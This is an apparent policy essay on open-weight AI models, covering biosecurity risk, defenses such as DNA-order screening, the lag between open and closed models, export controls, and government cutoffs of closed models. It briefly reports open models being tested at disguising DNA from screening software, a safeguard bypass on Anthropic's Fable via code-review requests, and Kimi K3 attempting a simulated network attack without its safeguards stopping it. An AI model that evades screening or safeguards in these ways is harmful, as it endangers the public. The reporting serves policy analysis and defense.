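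Laboratory work requires judgments that written tests rarely measure. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that existing tests use images selected for scientific papers, whereas working scientists face failed experiments and conflicting observations. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The best two agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose points for a different but sensible choice. The agents did better after a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to apply it. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind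 and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The history of bioterrorism is reassuring too. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, but in the early 1990s it released biological agents around Tokyo several times without a confirmed death. It then switched to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender worked in the government's biodefense program, so he already had the skills and materials that most terrorists lack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treats such an attack as a future event.

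This record suggests that motive and money aren't enough. An attacker also needs equipment, suitable materials, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people acquire by doing the work. The Active Site participants were given the equipment and materials. A terrorist would have to obtain both without attracting attention, and a language model can't physically supply them.

Some biologists think tacit knowledge offers less protection than this suggests. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) argue that the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills. One result from the Active Site trial supports them. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Producing the virus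 was much harder, so lack of experience still stops many people at some stage.

### How much the record can show

The other reply to the skeptics is that a single success could outweigh a great many failures. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, about three million times the toll of the anthrax letters. An attempt with a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that deadly would cause about 150 deaths on average.

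Past failures can't rule out a chance that small. If terrorists made 50 serious attempts to start a pandemic, each with a 5.8 percent chance of success, all 50 would still fail about one time in twenty. The actual record is weaker evidence than 50 such failures would be, because most known attackers used bacteria or toxins that don't spread easily from person to person, and so weren't attempting a pandemic.

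A weakness of this reply is that anyone can make a danger look overwhelming by multiplying an enormous harm by an invented probability. If the chance per attempt were one in ten billion, the same pandemic would add only 0.0015 expected deaths per attempt, and other causes of death would deserve more attention. The argument therefore needs evidence that AI raises the chance enough to matter, especially when a published model reaches a very large number of people. The laboratory trials are the best available evidence, but they are too small to detect changes in very rare events. A trial of 153 people can show whether many novices become competent, but it would probably miss a change that turned one person in a thousand into a serious threat.

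### Defenses that could change the balance

Governments can shift the balance in biology toward defense without first determining how much AI helps attackers. Some defenses make an attack harder to prepare, while others limit the damage. The rough figures below assume that a reusable respirator (a tight-fitting mask with replaceable filters) costs $30 and a portable air cleaner costs $200.

| Defense | Rough cost | Time to put in place | Main weakness |
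|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Low, since free screening software exists | Months, once a law requires it | Some suppliers may not comply |
| Wastewater monitoring for outbreaks | Around $100 million a year for a large country | One or two years | Gives earlier warning but doesn't stop infections |
| Respirators for 50 million essential workers | $1.5 billion | A year or more to stockpile, then days to hand out | Leaves most people unprotected |
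| One air cleaner for every ten Americans | About $7 billion, plus filters and electricity | Probably several years | Protects only the rooms that have one |
| A new vaccine | Over $10 billion for Warp Speed | 11 months for COVID-19, plus delivery | May not work |

Screening DNA orders is probably the most cost-effective measure. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many of the largest suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009, but Gounder points to gaps in the American system. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that in June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed a public letter asking Congress for more safeguards against biological weapons.

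AI may also weaken the screening of DNA orders. Reflection AI tested whether open models could disguise DNA sequences from screening software. Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46 percent, while Beam scored 28 percent. The test covered only ten sequences, other AI models did the grading, and nobody ordered any DNA, so these scores don't establish that a real supplier would fill the orders. Suppliers can also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Screening resembles browser security in that a small number of companies can fix a problem for everyone.

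If infections double every week, detecting an outbreak at a thousand infections instead of a million gives about ten more weeks to respond. Wastewater monitoring can provide early warning because infected people shed genetic material before many of them visit a doctor. But most programs look for known diseases. To catch an unfamiliar one, laboratories have to sequence much more of what they collect.

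Respirators, like the air filters in Buterin's scenario, help only if people already have them. In 2020 hospital staff reused disposable masks because factories couldn't keep up with demand. A stockpile for essential workers would keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running while everyone else stayed home. People can also make an effective air cleaner from a household fan and furnace filters for about $100, which would help in an emergency if shops still had filters.

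Developing vaccines faster would shorten the time that the other measures have to cover. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organization that funds vaccine research, wants a vaccine to be ready for first use within 100 days of scientists identifying a new threat. To meet that goal, researchers would have to develop prototypes for whole families of viruses in advance, and manufacturers would have to keep factories ready between outbreaks. Making and delivering billions of doses would take many more months.

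These measures work better together than separately. Suppose monitoring detects an outbreak at 1,000 infections. If infections keep doubling every week, about 20 million people will have caught the disease 100 days later, when the first vaccine is ready. If masks and cleaner air slow the doubling time to four weeks, the total will be about 12,000. If the spread is slowed this much but the vaccine takes 11 months, the total will be about four million. These numbers leave out the time needed to vaccinate people, but they show how a society that prepared well could contain an attack that would overwhelm one that relied on vaccines alone.

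Publishing a powerful model would help with only part of the work of defending against biological threats. More laboratories could design vaccines with it, and small DNA suppliers could use it to test their screening. Governments and building owners would still have to stockpile respirators and install air cleaners in schools, which they can start doing with existing technology.

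## Whether restriction can slow the spread of capability

Keeping a dangerous model private gives people time to build defenses, but only until another developer publishes a comparable one. In 2026, testers estimated that open-weight models were two to eight months behind closed ones. Governments can try to lengthen that lag in several ways, most of which work only before someone publishes the weights.

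### How far behind open models are

In tests published in July 2026, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then looked for older closed models that had done equally well. The easiest tasks suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually needed ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models through its longer simulated attacks on company networks. Its internal tests of open models from the first nine months of 2025 had found that they lagged closed models by six to ten months, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk.

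CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on hacking, software, science and mathematics. It used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks, so testers can compare models that weren't all given the same tests. Two months earlier, CAISI (2026) had assessed another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

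Epoch AI combines many tests into an index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking version. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, while the best closed models of October scored 171. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists the group's findings on general ability. Raschka measured general ability too, looking back from the day a model's weights became public to the first publicly available closed model with the same score.

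| Tester | Ability measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
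| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models of early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement is about which end date to use when measuring the lag. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5 and GPT-5.5 on April 23. GLM-5.3 was about six to seven months behind them if the lag is measured to mid-October, when Epoch published its analysis. If it is measured to late August, when Z.ai released the weights, the lag was four to six months, which is close to AISI's result for the previous model. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro likewise grew from 64 days at release to 93 days by December 3. The lag at release is more useful to defenders, because attackers can use the model from that day.

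How far an open model lags behind closed ones also depends on which hacking skill is tested. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, in Z.ai's results, the open model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, slightly more than Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can exploit flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent.

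Published tests may also overstate the ability of open models, because their developers could have trained on the questions, deliberately or not. On a well-known public test of fixing software, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42 and 61 percent. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test. AISI, however, made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

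None of these figures includes models that companies have built but not announced. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before announcing it, an open developer that seems to be four months behind is really seven months behind. Those hidden months affect the balance of power between the company and everyone else, but they help outside defenders only if the company shares the model or what it finds.

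The measurements also show only how old closed models were when open models matched them, not when open models will match today's best closed models. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not take full control through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. By the end of August, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, as Fasano and colleagues later confirmed. Anyone forecasting from Kimi K3's July result would have expected this to take longer.

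### How other developers catch up

Developers can catch up without access to anyone's secrets, because the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a level that only the richest could reach before. The performance effect is that the richest developers get better performance for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead, but they can't keep any particular ability to themselves for long.

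Data from Epoch AI suggests how much less computing power a newer model can need to match an older one. Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's general index. Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's xAI had released six months earlier, scored 147, but by Epoch's estimates it took about 86 times as much computing power to train. This is an extreme case, since Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative and xAI may not have used its computers very efficiently.

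Distillation can reduce the cost further, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to discover good solutions by trial and error. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation. GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer doesn't need to copy one particular model, since Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public. Z.ai could still have trained on answers from other strong closed models that were on sale by the summer.

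Theft would close the gap at once. A closed model as large as GLM-5.3, stored at one byte per parameter, would take about seven hours to copy over an ordinary 100-megabit connection. Limiting outgoing traffic to one megabit per second would stretch this to a month and give the developer's staff more time to notice. A government that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the theft would help one rival without giving the public access. But a single leaker can make a restricted model available to everyone. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week.

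### Chips and rented computers

Export controls on chips are meant to slow rivals by limiting their computing power. Since 2022 the United States has also worked with the Netherlands and Japan to keep chipmaking equipment from China, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power. But it points out that they did not stop DeepSeek from publishing a competitive model, which relied on better memory management and artificially generated training data. This is good evidence that chip controls are not a permanent barrier, but weaker evidence that they cause no delay, because nobody knows how much sooner DeepSeek would have succeeded with unlimited chips.

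The controls also had a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data center abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this as the easiest way around the rules. The United States has since tried to close the gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. But American policy is not consistent. The institute also notes that the decision to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips gives it high-end computing power it would not otherwise have.

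The best available estimate of the rule's effect comes from unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). They say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses foreign chips entirely. Suppose each new Moonshot model is two months behind when it comes out and nobody else publishes anything comparable. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release, and would average five. With a release every year, it would grow to 14 months and average eight. The rule would then add about three months to the average lag, or more if the chip shortage also left each new model further behind.

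Chip controls do much less to stop people from using a model that is already public, since criminals could rent the computing power for an attack like Epoch's on Firefox almost anywhere.

### Access to closed models

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are a chokepoint because few companies can make them. A closed model is another, because everyone who uses it goes through its developer. Once a model file has been published and thousands of people have copied it, there is no chokepoint.

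Even where a chokepoint exists, controls can cut off people they were not meant to restrict. The Commerce Department's order of June 12 required a license only for foreigners, inside or outside the United States, to access Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam writes, so it switched the models off for all its customers, including American defenders.

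The order may also lack a firm legal basis. One possible justification is that foreign users could distill the model, which would amount to exporting its technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but American export rules do not treat sharing the program with a foreigner as an export of its source code. By analogy, access to a model would not count as an export merely because the model could be distilled.

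Developers can act against distillation by closing suspicious accounts, limiting how many questions a customer may ask, or hiding the model's reasoning. Such measures also inconvenience honest customers. Researchers objected, for example, to Anthropic's policy of silently giving some of them worse answers. Governments can also threaten the companies that do the distilling. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Washington seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. By September, the Treasury secretary had described sanctions as "on the table", according to Lawfare.

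Such measures would mainly slow developers that depend heavily on copying. They can't prevent distillation from open models, since anyone who downloads one can query it without limit and nobody can cut off their access. Each strong open release therefore makes it cheaper for the next developer to build a strong model.

Extending export controls to open models themselves would be even harder. Just Security points out that developers would have to verify the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access but do little to prevent domestic misuse.

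### Testing before release

Mandatory tests take place before a model's release, while somebody can still stop it. Tech Policy Press supports requiring open developers to reduce risks, although it calls a ban on open models a terrible idea. A country's tests work best for developers who are subject to its laws. American officials can't make a company in Beijing wait for their results. The US government's CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, which was 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. Even a two-week delay like the one before GLM-5.3's release would have been too short for that assessment.

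UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on a single set of tests, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run.

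An official with the power to block the release would have had four days to decide based on that evidence. The case does show that foreign testers can examine a Chinese model before its weights are public if the developer makes it available early enough. Even where governments can't impose a longer delay, they could encourage one by offering thorough testing in return.

### Bans on use

Amodei objects to barring businesses from using Chinese open models on the grounds that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. This objection is hard to rebut for direct misuse.

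A ban could still have indirect effects. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability might persuade hosts to drop these models or screen requests, which would inconvenience less capable criminals. More determined criminals could rent servers abroad and run the models themselves, or hijack servers, as attackers have reportedly done already.

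A ban might also deprive Chinese developers of money, but businesses that download a model and run it themselves usually pay its developer nothing. CAISI's report puts Z.ai's revenue for 2025 at $105 million. The company's market value rose from $7 billion in January 2026 to $65 billion in July, so it can probably raise far more from investors than it earns from American customers. Investors may care about foreign sales, though, and a ban supported by many countries would hurt Chinese developers more than an American one.

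A ban on Chinese models would mostly hurt legitimate users. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That difference matters to a security team that tests its own network every day. A ban would also have denied Hugging Face the model it used when American ones refused to help. There may be other reasons to keep Chinese models out of sensitive systems, such as fear of hidden flaws, but preventing criminal use is not a good reason.

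### China's own reasons to hold back

The best open models are Chinese, so American rules on publication can achieve little unless China also restricts releases. By Raschka's measure, the lag on December 3 would still have been 93 days if every American developer had stopped publishing. It would have been about three months longer if China had kept its models closed while American companies kept publishing. Just Security warns that ending open development in the United States would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models without slowing China.

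Chinese officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, three anonymous people told Reuters. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) interprets this as a sign that China, like the United States, now treats advanced AI as a national asset. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that concern about American models such as Mythos had increased the pressure to protect Chinese technology. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts thought the rules might change soon.

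These motives are mostly about keeping an advantage, not protecting foreigners from hackers. But a developer can't publish weights only inside China, so a serious limit on foreign access would have the same effect as a safety rule. China also has safety reasons to limit access, because its companies run much of the same software as everyone else's and an engineered virus would not stop at its border.

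China's leaders have not settled whether to restrict open releases. In a July speech Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage open source, and some observers concluded that China would keep publishing whatever the risk. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Chinese law on generative AI gives development and security equal weight. Since the speech, Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 and Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so any limits have not yet stopped the strongest releases. Open models win Chinese companies users and influence abroad, which gives Beijing a reason to keep allowing them. However, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI took Z.ai's short delay as evidence that Chinese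 developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights.

Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, expected the planned talks between the US and Chinese governments to reflect a change in their rivalry more than an easing of it. Even rivals might manage a narrow agreement not to publish models with certain dangerous abilities, such as guiding a beginner through making a pandemic virus. Neither side would have to give up its own advanced AI, and each would quickly notice a violation because anyone can see an open release. But by then the weights would be out, so the agreement would depend on each government controlling its companies beforehand. The two countries would also have to agree on how to test models for these abilities, and the Japanese institute's first result for GLM-5.3 shows that a test can badly underestimate what a model can do.

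### How much time restriction can buy

Falling costs limit how long any of this can work. Suppose a restriction makes it k times as expensive to train a model with some dangerous ability, while the normal cost of reaching that ability falls by a factor of r each year. A developer with a fixed budget then has to wait longer by

delay in years = log k / log r

If the cost of training falls to a third of its previous level every year, a restriction that doubles the cost delays the spread of a capability by about eight months, and a tenfold increase delays it by about two years. If the cost falls to a tenth every year, those delays shrink to less than four months and to one year. These rates are only illustrations. To keep the capability out of reach permanently, governments would have to tighten the restriction every year, as fast as training gets cheaper.

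Restriction most delays developers that want to match the frontier soon after it moves. There are few enough of these developers for officials to know them all, and they need thousands of advanced chips, which governments can track. Chip controls and action against distillation could plausibly keep them several months further behind, and mandatory testing could stop dangerous releases by the companies subject to it. The same measures hardly affect a small company that reaches the same capability two or three years later with ordinary hardware. By then, people may not need a data center to run a model with that capability, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

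A permanent barrier would therefore have to be outside the models, for example at the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Restricting models can still provide a useful delay if the United States and China both take part. Several extra months would be enough for a browser maker to repair a long list of flaws, but only a small part of the years that Amodei expects biological defense to take.

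## Whether open release spreads power

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but far fewer people can run a large one, and fewer still can run it at a scale that would trouble a government or a big company. But the alternative to open release is access that a company or an official can withdraw.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any moment. Most layers contain 896 groups of weights, called experts, and use only 16 of them for each token. This saves much calculation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts.

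The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. It would take a day and a half to download over a 100-megabit connection and would fit on a cheap hard drive. But running the model at a useful speed requires holding all of it in the memory of AI chips. The weights alone would fill 49 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, so using such cards is possible only in theory.

Published figures for the hardware needed to run Kimi K3 vary. The low ones are for getting the model to work at all, and the high ones are for serving many people efficiently. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from a free software project for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and notes that K3 barely fits in a server with eight B300s. The minimum with Nvidia's B200 is sixteen. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* describes a setup that uses 32 of the older H200 chips for a single copy of the model. Moonshot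 itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

One user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that sixteen H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request, so a 2,000-token answer would take about two minutes. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, or fewer than three for each request. On sixteen GB300s, which are newer chips, vLLM reached 370 tokens a second for one user, with the help of a small model that predicts several tokens ahead.

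Few individuals could buy such machines, but many could rent them for a weekend. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 at a spot price of $64 an hour, a discounted rate for machines it may take back, so two days would cost about $3,100. Many people don't need to rent machines, because hosting companies will run the model for them. *Under the Hood* (Dieu and Murthy, 2026) describes how the cloud company DigitalOcean offered K3 on the day of its release.

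Customers therefore gained a choice of suppliers, but most didn't gain independence. A hosting company can screen requests, close an account or obey a government order. Someone who rents bare machines and installs K3 has more privacy, but the owner can still switch the machines off. Only organizations with their own AI servers can run K3 without anyone's permission. Everyone else can get similar independence by running smaller models, which reach a given level of ability later than larger ones.

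### One good answer or ten billion tokens

Some attacks need very little computing. Epoch AI's attack on Firefox took at most 48 hours and about $1,000 per version, and a would-be bioterrorist might need only a few good answers about a failed laboratory procedure. But many forms of power, such as watching a population, replacing officials and automating AI research, depend on doing an enormous amount of work every day.

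If a government wanted a model like K3 to write a 200-token assessment of each of 50 million people every day, the model would have to produce ten billion tokens a day. At the rate in the H200 report, sixteen chips produce about 12.7 million tokens a day, so the government would need about 12,600 chips, plus more to process everyone's messages. Better chips and software would make this number several times smaller. Either way, a rich state could afford the chips, unlike a newspaper or an opposition party.

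Suppose the government has 160,000 such chips and its opponents have 160. Publishing K3 lets the opponents run ten copies, while the government can run ten thousand. If a task needs one good answer, the opponents can do it about as well. If results grow in proportion to the work done, the government gets a thousand times as much. The opponents are still better off than with no model, but publication doesn't narrow the gap in computing power, which Bostrom expected to decide who has influence once everyone has the same algorithms.

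A few good answers can also help citizens. A reporter can search leaked contracts for signs of corruption, and a lawyer can prepare a challenge to an unlawful arrest. Privacy may be the best reason to do such work on an open model. Anthropic keeps data from customers of its Fable model for 30 days to investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A court order or a break-in could expose a reporter's questions during that time. A newspaper that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't send those questions to an AI company.

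But the reporter and the lawyer need voters and judges to act on their work, and a ruler who can ignore voters and judges can ignore that work, however good it is. A person who releases a virus doesn't need anyone else to act. So a published model that is good at both law and virology could help a small attacker more than it helps citizens against a state. Removing the model's knowledge of virology before release would weaken this objection.

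Companies have benefited most clearly so far. Fortune reported that Cursor used an earlier Kimi model to help build its coding agent, that the delivery company DoorDash used Kimi for some of its simpler work, and that the AI startup Thinking Machines used Kimi to generate training data. This is good evidence that open weights help companies compete with the largest AI developers, but hardly evidence that open weights restrain governments.

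### Who will publish the next one

Moonshot had a practical reason to let others run K3. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026) reports that within days of announcing the model, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly reached the capacity of its computers. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that releasing a model openly can turn other companies' computing power into an advantage for its developer. Moonshot will no longer have this reason to publish its models if it ever has enough computers to serve everyone itself.

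It is currently a long way from that. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reports that Moonshot has discussed a much larger successor, Kimi K4, but would need more of Nvidia's advanced chips to train it. In November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the American government and American AI companies were cracking down on methods Chinese developers have long relied on. The supply of strong open models therefore depends partly on decisions by the American government. If K4 is published and is much larger, even fewer people will be able to run it.

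Beijing has similar power over the supply, because most of the leading open models are Chinese. Neither government can switch off a downloaded copy. A foreign user of K3 is therefore safer from a sudden cutoff than a foreign user of a closed American model, but still can't count on getting the next version.

Chinese open models weaken American companies' hold on AI, but that may leave two centers of power instead of one. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned against "two hegemons who each control part of the world" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). American companies such as Meta and Amazon have also published open models, which helps spread power, but each can stop whenever publishing no longer suits its business.

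Developers can also keep their best models for themselves or for chosen customers. Moonshot AI's own comparison tested K3 against Fable 5, the version that Anthropic sold to the public. K3 scored 81.2 on one software engineering test, compared with 86.6 for Fable 5, and was slightly ahead on some other tests. But selected organizations could use Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on hacking.

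Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, would take this much further. He proposes that the American government help pay for training the strongest models and keep their full abilities for itself and its partners, while the public gets "heavily neutered" versions. He sees this as a continuation of current policy. If he is right about where policy is going, an open developer might be two months behind the best public model and years behind the one the government uses. The developer also couldn't use distillation to copy abilities that the public can't access.

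### How closed access failed in 2026

The case for relying on closed models got much weaker on June 12, 2026, when an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that somebody had got around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without any workaround. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government didn't publish evidence that would let anyone else judge.

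The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known action of its kind under American export controls. The most natural legal tool was a Biden administration rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items, but, as Harvard Law Review explains, the Trump administration had rescinded it in May 2025.

Nolan reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, and that a former French prime minister compared AI to electricity that somebody else can unplug. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concluded that such cutoffs were no longer hypothetical. Marc Warner, who heads the AI company Faculty, told Fortune that almost nobody had taken the possibility seriously before. Even after the cutoff, 43 percent of respondents in a survey that Fortune cited put cost and performance ahead of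 independence from foreign suppliers.

Open models could have helped those who were cut off, but there is little evidence of how many people switched. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights four days after the order. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports a surge in the use of Chinese AI, which it attributes to businesses trying to save money. It also describes GLM-5.2 as able to run on standard consumer hardware, which is doubtful because even a compressed copy needs far more memory than an ordinary gaming card has. For most of Anthropic's customers, the easiest replacement was another closed model, the company's own Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout.

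An open model would matter more if Washington cut off every American model at once. A European hospital could keep using GLM-5.2 if it ran the model on its own servers, but might lose it too if it relied on an American cloud company. Nolan cites European Union figures showing that the bloc gets 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside. The United States and China together have about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

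#### Permission to release

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI stating that it did not create any mandatory licensing of new models. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026).

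The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, which is generally friendlier to the administration's technology policy, also describes the result as involuntary licensing in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. The administration finished a written framework in August and declined to publish it.

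Secret rules make favoritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that quietly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. If it did, an open model a few months behind the best would reduce the excluded party's disadvantage, and officials couldn't choose who downloaded it. But they could still pressure an American developer before it released the weights, so a planned release offers no protection until the weights are public.

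#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic tried to limit what the US government could do with its model Claude, seeking assurances that the military wouldn't use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defense work.

Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the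 full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

This case raises problems for both sides of the debate about openness. It shows how a government can punish a company that tries to restrain it, so relying on responsible AI companies to check state power is risky. But an open model would have suited the Pentagon well, because the developer could not have enforced limits once the Pentagon had downloaded it.

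### Dispersing power without publishing dangerous weights

Societies have other ways to keep a few people from controlling AI, and none of them requires giving everyone the weights of a model with expert virology skills. These other methods can all fail, though mostly in different ways from open release.

The simplest is to have several competing developers. When Anthropic's models went offline, customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. Competition works less well when the threat is a government with authority over all the competitors, as OpenAI found two weeks later. Competition also lets an army that dislikes one supplier's terms look for another whose terms it prefers. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Developers in several countries would be harder for any one government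 to control. Nolan reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a group could fall too far behind to matter, and its chips would probably still come from Nvidia.

Guaranteed access would limit when a company or government could cut someone off. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law and grounded in technical facts. The Center for American Progress proposes that the government disclose its reasons, that courts review them and that Congress be able to overrule them. These rules would also have to let developers exclude dangerous users, and an official could abuse that exception. Courts may also be too slow. The Pentagon dispute began in February and was still unresolved nine months later, and by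 then a customer might no longer want the model it had been waiting for. A right of access to a closed model also wouldn't give users privacy from its developer.

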